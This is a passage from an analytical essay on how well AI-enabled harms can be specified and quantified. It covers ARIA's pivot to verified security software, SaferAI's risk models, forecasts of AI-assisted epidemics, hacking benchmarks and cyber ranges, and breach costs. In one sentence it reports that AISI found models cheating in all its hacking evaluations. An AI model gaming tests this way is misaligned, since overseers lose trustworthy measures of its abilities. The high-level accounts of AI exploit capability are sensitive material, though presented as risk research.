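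In November 2025, ARIA changed the direction of its Safeguarded AI programme. It had planned to give £18 million to a team that would develop specialised machine learning for the programme, but cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had concluded that leading AI companies would soon produce many of the same capabilities (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). ARIA decided to expand its tools for modelling and proof instead. Dalrymple's main idea for demonstrating these tools was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control.

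Dalrymple gave several reasons for the new applications. AI was advancing faster than he had expected, so the programme needed to have an effect sooner. Researchers also get feedback much faster in information technology than in other fields. HACMS had already shown that verified software could resist attack, and AI might make such software cheaper to produce. He also wanted tools to help people oversee long research projects carried out by AI.

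Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, she named cybersecurity as its first focus, citing urgent need and unusually good prospects for progress. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) explains that the need is urgent because AI helps attackers and defenders about equally to find flaws, but defenders also have to install the repairs, which takes time. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

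ARIA offered £20 million for verified security software that same month. In the call for proposals, Ammann limits the claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending bits to code running on hardware. She argues that engineers can in principle describe every route such an attack could take. The definition excludes attacks that rely on tricking employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. According to the call, pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the damage would remain even if the programme succeeded completely. The call also warns that a specification may be incomplete or a threat model may omit a real attack. ARIA therefore plans to work in eight-week cycles. Teams build and verify software for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the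 results and choosing a new target.

Tegmark's recent work has also focused on software. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports that AI models could write a program and prove it correct from a given specification in 82 percent of tasks in the Dafny programming language, compared with 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. His team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal. In 2023, he and Omohundro had already described computer security as easier and better specified than a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct.

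ARIA's decision is only modest evidence that cyber harms are easier to specify. Tractability was one of its reasons, but the growing threat from AI-assisted hackers and the need for quick results would have favoured cybersecurity even if biology had been equally easy to formalise. The programme's different aims for science are stronger evidence. Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in fields such as epidemiology, climate and economics, where evidence is mixed and causes are uncertain.

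A consistency check might find that one part of an epidemic model uses an infectious period of five days while another uses ten. Correcting the mismatch would make the model more useful and easier to audit. But if both parts used the same wrong number, the model could pass the check and still give a false forecast.

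## Risk models that put numbers on harm

American nuclear regulators once argued that even the worst reactor accident would harm nobody, because physical barriers would contain the radioactive material. In 1966 experts recognised that the molten core of a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely, which required a numerical estimate of its probability.

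*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes WASH-1400, a study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. The analysts assigned a probability to each event in the trees and combined the probabilities.

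When the work began, one technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the study, and in 1979 the commission rejected some of the findings. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, developed from minor failures of this kind. The commission later adopted a benchmark for core damage of less than one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year.

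None of this required a formal specification of harm. A risk model needs only a unit, such as deaths or dollars, and estimates of how often losses of different sizes occur. If the approach carries over to AI, regulators could compare and limit risks that nobody can define exactly. Jackson and colleagues think it is harder to apply to AI because engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, while general-purpose AI systems operate in too many settings for a complete list.

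### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, has adapted the nuclear approach. Its review of methods, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), would keep guarantees for events that are unacceptable at any probability and use estimates for the rest. The estimates come from a procedure set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025):

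1. Analysts choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. They break each scenario into factors that people can estimate separately.
3. They estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. For each factor that AI might change, they pick an indicator of AI capability, such as a benchmark.
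5. Experts estimate what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a range for the total.

The factors combine as follows:

yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

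The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each of its steps. Experts estimate each of these chances on the assumption that the attacker has completed the previous step.

In a hypothetical example, 50 criminal groups each attack 20 small companies a year, making 1,000 attempts. Each attack takes four steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so 2 percent of attempts, or 20, succeed. At $250,000 each, the successful attacks cost $5 million a year. If an AI system raises the last step's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4, the damage doubles to $10 million.

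If AI also lets each group make 30 attempts instead of 20, the damage reaches $15 million, three times the baseline. On a logarithmic scale, the easier last step accounts for 63 percent of that increase and the extra attempts for 37 percent. A defender could use this breakdown to decide where to spend money.

Step five depends most on judgement, because nobody has data that connect a benchmark score to a criminal's success rate. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again.

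### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs, the simplest, to espionage by leading states, the most demanding. Others include sabotage of infrastructure and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The researchers took the steps of each attack from the ATT&CK catalogue. Their indicators were two benchmarks of 40 tasks each: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards.

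Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 estimates with reasons, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, then revise them after a workshop. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude to answer as five different experts and asked one human specialist to look for implausible values.

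Estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers used the best AI of late 2025, with the largest proportional rise in phishing. It was higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently gained more from AI, and no single factor drove the increase in every scenario. The estimated ranges generally widened as the assumed AI became more capable.

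In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. Claude reasoned that current AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But it also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. A small chance of enormous losses raises the baseline's average, so reducing that chance lowers the average even if the typical loss stays the same. Murray and colleagues think both causes contributed, so the fall is weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

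The study's largest increase, for phishing, depends on Claude's judgement of how hacking skill translates into skill at writing fraudulent emails, because neither benchmark tests how well an AI system deceives people. Murray and colleagues list the lack of such a benchmark among the study's limitations.

Both Claude and the nine experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times Claude's. If the experts are closer to the truth, the other eight models probably understate the effect of AI. But one expert apparently overlooked the baseline number of attackers without AI, and gave a figure with AI that was only a third of it.

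Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They have not checked the models against real incidents, and the baseline data are poor because attackers seldom reveal their failures and victims often hide their losses. The models also hold defences fixed while attackers improve. They cover only familiar kinds of attack and do not treat rare, extreme losses separately.

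Another simplification is to treat the factors as independent. An expert might think an AI system is equally likely to be good at hacking, with a 0.8 chance of success at each of four steps, or bad at it, with a 0.2 chance at each. The average chance per step is 0.5, and multiplying that across the four steps gives about 6 percent. But a system that is good at one step is good at all of them, so the correct figure is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, or about 21 percent. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by drawing all the factors in a simulated run from the same expert and by tying them to benchmark scores. Removing the error would require many more estimates. As Jackson and colleagues point out, five factors form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten factors form 45.

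Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, add that models covering a few chosen scenarios tend to give a lower bound on total risk. A company can use such a bound to help choose between defences, but not to show that risk stays below a limit.

### Asking for the total instead

In the online discussion of SaferAI's work, one critic suggested the simpler method of describing an AI system to security experts in detail and asking how much damage it would do in a year. The critic expected this to be more accurate because the formula omits how people react. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses push companies to improve their defences.

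These reactions could easily outweigh the effect the formula captures. In the example above, AI doubled the damage from $5 million to $10 million by making the last step easier. If the profits drew in another 50 groups, the damage would double again to $20 million. If companies instead responded by halving the attackers' chance at the first step, the damage would fall back to $5 million. An expert who estimates the total can allow for both reactions.

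SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to answer. Experts asked a broad question may each picture a different attack, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. A single total also doesn't show where the risk comes from. The researchers cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking up a question produced better estimates, but acknowledged that these were old and might not apply to their models. They agreed that the biggest drawback was probably that their models were static, because a single figure for attacks per actor doesn't capture how behaviour changes after a first attack. They hoped to use direct estimates of the total to calibrate the detailed ones.

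The critic was not reassured by experts agreeing more easily on narrow questions. If they agree on every part but would still disagree about the total, they disagree about how to combine the parts, and the analyst's formula hides that disagreement.

The critic's objection is a strong reason not to treat SaferAI's totals as forecasts. But a defender who wants to know which step of an attack to block needs the breakdown, and Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give different totals yet rank the possible defences in the same order. It is still unclear whether direct estimates are more accurate, because the researchers had not yet compared the two methods.

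A risk model could include some reactions by attackers and defenders. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, to revise experts' initial assumptions as observations arrive. The strength of a defence can be one of the variables, but a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent the two sides repeatedly responding to each other.

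### The same formula in two fields

SaferAI has begun to apply its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) have already tried a version of it on cyberattacks and biological weapons in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, but could produce a figure only for cyberattacks.

They estimated that public access to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks. Part of their evidence was a test in which AI agents try to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, though so few attempts leave a wide margin of error.

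Most of the other inputs were the researchers' own assumptions, scaled to an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also counted no benefit to defenders, even though about 73 percent of the added damage came from phishing and other common attacks, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. Without those attacks, about $18 billion of the added damage would remain. Anterola and colleagues therefore claim strongly only that the added damage exceeds $1 billion a year, which holds across the whole range of loss estimates.

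For biology, Anterola and colleagues divided an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and concluded that there was too little evidence for a defensible number. Existing tests mostly measure whether an AI system supplies useful knowledge, which matters most in the early stages. Later stages depend more on materials and practical skill, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how AI affects those stages. Anterola and colleagues gave no figure for how many people attempt an attack each year or how many people a successful attack would harm.

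In these models, even a lot of help with information may barely raise the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain very difficult. The absolute increase is small, but because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied together, if AI makes success at the planning stage four times as likely, overall success also becomes four times as likely. The small increase is therefore reassuring only if we know that success at the physical stages is improbable, and those are the stages with the least evidence. A model can also underestimate the chance of passing a stage when an attacker could pass it in more than one way. For example, two independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give a combined chance of 19 percent.

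*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) builds on a seven-step chain for biological attacks that Sandberg and Nelson published in 2020, and argues that ESM3, an AI model for biology, could make four of the steps easier. Unlike ATT&CK, which records what attackers have done, such a chain describes what an attacker would have to do. Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent of ATT&CK for biological weapons or for harmful manipulation. Cyber modellers can also consult records of incidents and losses, and can have an AI system attempt a realistic attack on a copy of the target. Biological modellers have few past attacks to study and must rely on partial laboratory tests and written questions.

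### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Other researchers have published numbers for biology anyway, mostly by asking people for them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled an epidemic that one person, or a group of up to five, starts deliberately. The model has six factors:

- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
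- what share would escape detection and other obstacles
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely the release is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti based the values on past cases, comparisons with other rare events, and interviews with experts. In the main AI scenario, AI enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning. If nobody takes countermeasures, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. In almost every year nobody would die, but the average includes a small chance of an epidemic that might kill around 2.5 million people.

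The 14,000 estimate has a range of 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. If AI also helped to identify new dangerous viruses, the estimate would be 50,000, with a range of 3,000 to 984,000. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their central estimates were similar or somewhat lower. Because they were reviewing Righetti's work, their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

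Two surveys asked respondents to estimate the total directly, as SaferAI's critic recommended for cyberattacks. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, questioned 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 people, including virologists. Both surveys counted accidents as well as attacks, so their figures cover more than Righetti's.

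| Source | Event | Yearly chance without the AI advance | With the AI advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Deliberate epidemic started by one to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% (90% range 0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches the best team of virologists on a written test |
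| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% (middle half of forecasts 0.005–1%) | 0.7% if AI makes novices five times as successful at laboratory tasks |

The central estimates look close, but individual experts disagree widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more, a difference of at least 200-fold. Righetti notes that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents have also reached vastly different conclusions.

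Most respondents in both surveys expected safeguards or evidence to matter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study by Williams and colleagues, the experts' median estimate was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

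Researchers can't check the epidemic forecasts yet, but they have checked two related predictions. Most of the people Williams and colleagues surveyed expected AI to match the best team of virologists on the written test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues' respondents overestimated how well novices with AI help would do at practical work. Their median forecast was that 27 percent would complete three core laboratory tasks in a trial, but only about 5 percent did. Virologists had the highest median forecast (40 percent), followed by biosecurity experts and then superforecasters (16 percent). The groups were small, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but the order held more than three-quarters of the time when the researchers resampled the forecasts.

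So the experts underestimated how fast AI would improve on a test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. In SaferAI's fifth step, experts have to make this conversion from test scores to practical success. If they misjudge it in biology as they did here, a simulation will carry the error into the total.

Researchers can learn little about which epidemic forecast is right by waiting. If the yearly chance is 0.15 percent, the probability of 50 years without such an epidemic is 93 percent, and if the yearly chance is 1 percent, the probability is still 61 percent. By the rule of three, ruling out the higher figure would take about 300 years without such an epidemic. Common cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to test a model of them within a few years, if they can get the data. But a cyberattack that blacked out a continent would be as hard to forecast as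 an epidemic.

### Pricing a disputed outcome

Biological modellers can at least count deaths. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points to a similar advantage in climate science, where researchers attach probabilities to measurable quantities such as sea level rise. Some social harms also have a natural unit. Phishing fits SaferAI's formula because the victim loses a sum of money, and other kinds of fraud could too.

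Political persuasion is hard to fit into this formula. The newspaper article about the vaccinated doctor had no attacker and no series of steps at which someone might fail, and its effect was spread over millions of readers. Even if researchers could count the effects, they would still have to decide how harmful those effects were. Suppose a chatbot talks to a million voters and changes the votes of 1 percent. The first three factors of the formula then come to 10,000 votes, but the last factor, damage per success, depends on whether the chatbot deceived those voters or gave them good reasons.

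A modeller could still enter a range of prices for a changed vote and run the simulation. The result would look like the range for ransomware, but the uncertainty would be of a different kind, because better records of attacks would narrow the ransomware range, while no record of votes would establish the right price for a changed vote.

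## Whether a successful exploit predicts real damage

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed. Two pieces of malicious software soon used it. In May, WannaCry locked files on computers around the world until a security researcher registered a web address found in its code, which unexpectedly switched it off. NotPetya followed in June, entering companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spreading using the exploit and stolen passwords. Andy Greenberg (2018) reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* that the White House estimated NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion.

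A security engineer would define the breach the same way for every computer that either program took over, as an outsider running code there without permission. That definition is exact, but it does not distinguish a home computer from one that runs a container port. The damage depended on which companies had installed Microsoft's patch, how they had connected their networks and whether their backups survived.

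Critics can therefore object that this comparison between fields is uneven, because security engineers specify a breach, which is only a proxy for harm, while people expect biologists to specify the harm itself. Lost money, closed hospital wards and deaths after a cyberattack depend on people and institutions, much as deaths in an epidemic do. An exact specification of a breach is more useful the more closely breaches track damage.

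### What hacking tests measure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI agents on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and involves the 32-step network attack that Anterola and colleagues used in their damage estimate. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

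AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May 2026 results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is 26 to 88 percent for six successes in ten, and 7 to 65 percent for three.

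AISI also estimates each model's time horizon from a set of shorter hacking tasks. Tasks are measured by how long a human expert would take, and the horizon is the length of task that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months, or grew almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The human times are uncertain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.

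A time horizon counts each task as a success or a failure. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, argue that exploitation has stages and that a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how far an attacker gets. They test agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome and many other browsers. An agent receives the repair for a flaw and can work out from it what was wrong. It then has 300 turns to build an exploit against a version of V8 with all its standard defences on.

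The benchmark awards up to 16 marks for each flaw. An agent earns the first marks for reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. It earns later ones for controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such faults, and then for escaping it. It earns the top mark for running code of the attacker's choice. A computer checks each stage, in some cases by hiding a random number, much like a flag.

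The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and often caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, on one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws. Occasional hints from people raised that only to 21, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*. A test that counted a crash as success would have hidden most of the difference between the models.

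Even the top level of ExploitBench, running code inside a browser engine, is only a step towards stealing money or stopping a service. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* points out that the benchmark does not yet measure whether a model can find new flaws or turn an exploit into a complete weapon. Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that the results might not hold for web applications, which differ greatly from a browser.

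### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. AISI's set of hacking tasks was nearly saturated by May 2026. It contained only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit on how much text the model could process.

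To estimate the task length, or horizon, at which a model's success rate falls to 80 percent, AISI needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If the model passes every task, any horizon beyond the longest task fits the results equally well. AISI keeps the limit on text so that models still fail often enough for it to calculate a horizon, but the resulting figure understates what they can do with more text.

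Scores can also saturate well below 100 percent, because some tasks are impossible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5 percent of the descriptions in CyberGym are too vague to identify the intended flaw. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60 to 70 percent of that benchmark's 898 flaws let an attacker run code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. If the ceiling is 65 percent, that is about two-thirds of the achievable score.

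AI systems soon beat new hacking benchmarks. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that one security company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. ExploitBench appeared in May 2026, and by September OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on it.

That perfect score may partly reflect memorization. The flaws in ExploitBench were already public, so the model's training data might have included solutions to them. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new set. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent on the original set and 5.5 percent on the new one.

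A fall that steep suggests that the original scores overstated how well the models handle unfamiliar flaws. The models may have remembered the older flaws, but the newer ones may also be harder to exploit, or OpenAI may have scored the two sets differently. GPT-6 Astra did not depend on memory alone, since it found and used two flaws during the second test that nobody had reported.

A model can also pass an automatic check without using the skill the tester wanted to measure, because the check establishes only that the model produced the required result. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

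### From an empty network to a defended one

In AISI's first two ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, and the designers have built in a route to the objective. Nobody is monitoring the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker. A real company may have staff who notice odd behaviour and disconnect the affected computers.

Detection matters most in long attacks. Suppose an agent can always complete the 32 steps on an empty network, but on a defended network each step has a 5 percent chance of alerting someone who stops the attack. If those chances are independent, the agent finishes only about 19 percent of the time (0.95³²). With a 1 percent chance per step, it finishes about 72 percent of the time. The agent always succeeds on the empty network in both cases, so a company cannot use that test to learn which chance of detection applies to its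 own network. The calculation also leaves out speed, and a fast agent might finish before anyone responds to the first alert.

AISI spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with a security-reviewed design and no planted route to compromise. AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

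GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that reached the end. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply a failure rate of at most about 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so it is reliable under these conditions. However, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly and to test starting positions both outside and inside it.

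Zero Energy showed that models can find a route nobody planted, which removed one doubt about the earlier results. It did not show how they would fare against people. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* notes that the network had no real users and no team monitoring it. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions of the models. A criminal would have to get round those safeguards, break into the network in the first place, and then evade its defenders or finish before they could respond.

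Reports on GPT-6 Astra also differ over how well it copes with strong technical defences. Irregular found that the model solved 39 percent of the challenges Irregular had rated hard but none in the top tier, and that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It exploited one browser only because the test had disabled a layer of protection. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The two organisations used different targets and methods, and "hardened" has no standard definition. Testers can confirm each breach, but anyone who claims that a model can defeat well-protected systems is generalising from the systems the testers chose.

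### Attacks outside the tests

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports figures from the security company VulnCheck. By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

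Even a share as small as 1.4 percent can mean many exploited flaws. In a total of 100,000 it means 1,400, and if the share held steady while the total more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws more than doubled too. The share is also a poor measure of damage, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or thousands. It may also be too low, since some exploitation goes unnoticed and attackers may yet use flaws that organisations recorded only recently.

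Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was the leap Anthropic had described. It combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can build exploits, and found the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. After the model's release, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities by 21 organisations, whose members included users of Mythos Preview, rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, which may have contributed as much to the rise as the model's abilities did.

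The software library curl was a harder test, because its maintainers had already examined the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

Epoch AI still concluded that if such models became widely available, organisations would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Some practitioners doubted how much would change in the near term. Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, told Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that the model was a real technical advance, but that the alarm went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would carry over to real-world use.

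Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack put some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days. The incident shows that such damage is possible, but a single case cannot show how often a model that passes a test will cause it.

Exploits can also prevent damage. A maintainer with a working exploit knows that a suspected flaw is real and can repair it before an attacker uses it. Epoch AI thinks this is one of Mythos Preview's main practical advantages over earlier models, because people waste less time on false alarms. A model that writes working exploits in tests could therefore increase or reduce damage, depending on who has it and how quickly they act.

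### Severity scores

Many security teams use CVSS severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first. If experts scored flaws consistently and high scores went with heavy damage, the scores would help predict the harm from a successful exploit.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users. Participants disagreed about some questions even for very common kinds of flaw. When 59 of them later scored the same flaws again, 68 percent gave different severity ratings. Differences in training or employer might explain disagreement between experts, but they don't readily explain why the same person's ratings changed.

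Even consistent scores would not necessarily predict attacks. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, compared flaws that attackers had used with similar flaws that they had not. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. A published demonstration exploit was a significantly better guide, and an exploit sold on criminal markets was better still.

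This study is some of the best evidence that attackers are more likely to use a flaw outside the laboratory if a working exploit for it exists. But it dates from a period when writing an exploit took scarce human skill, so people usually wrote one only if they thought the flaw was worth the effort. If AI systems can write exploits for most flaws, the existence of an exploit will no longer help identify the flaws attackers want. The study also predicts only which flaws attackers will use, not how much harm they will do.

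### What breaches cost

The typical data breach is fairly cheap, but a few are extremely expensive. Romanosky (2016), in *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents*, found that the median breach in a sample of American incidents cost about $170,000, while the mean was $5.87 million, almost 35 times as much. If we know only that a breach occurred, either figure could therefore be a poor estimate of its cost.

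Researchers disagree about how extreme the largest losses can be. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied the number of personal records stolen in each breach. They found that the probability of losing more than x records falls roughly in proportion to

x^(−0.7).

Under this rule, breaches above a given size are about five times as common as breaches above ten times that size. Since the larger breaches are ten times as big but only a fifth as frequent, each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as many stolen records as the step before. The total grows without limit, so the distribution has no finite mean, as is true for any exponent of 1 or less. The average in a sample therefore tends to keep rising as researchers collect more data.

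The size of a real breach is limited because the number of people is finite. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, found that another curve, the log-normal distribution, described breach sizes well. It also allows for very large breaches but has a finite mean. The two curves can look similar across the observed sizes and still give very different probabilities for a breach larger than any so far. A forecast of catastrophic losses therefore depends heavily on which curve is used, and past data may not settle that choice. The choice affects any model that multiplies the chance of a successful attack by an average loss, as SaferAI's estimates do.

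When a cyberattack may have contributed to a death, investigators have to decide what would have happened without it. In 2020, ransomware disrupted a hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city. She died after a delay of about an hour. German prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide but concluded that she would probably have died anyway. The breach was certain, but its role in her death depended on the same kind of counterfactual that makes societal harm hard to measure.

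Researchers can compare groups instead of judging single cases. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals before and after ransomware attacks with hospitals that were not attacked. It estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate is useful, but like other epidemiological findings, it depends on assumptions about how similar the groups were and cannot identify which patients would otherwise have lived.

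On damage, then, the objection is largely right. Exactness about the breach does not carry over to money or deaths.

### Failures outside the model

The objection extends to proofs, because even a breach can go unpredicted if the world model omits the way it happens, as with Rowhammer.

Devices that join a protected Wi-Fi network first exchange a series of messages, called a handshake, to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, researchers proved that this handshake kept the key secret and confirmed the identities of both sides. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker within radio range could still read some of the traffic. The attack, known as KRACK, made a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter that should change with every message, so the device encrypted different messages in the same way and exposed information about them.

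KRACK did not contradict the proof, because the attacker never learned the key. The model described how the two sides agreed on a key, but not when or how often a device installed it. Users wanted their messages to stay private, but the theorem covered only the secrecy of the key.

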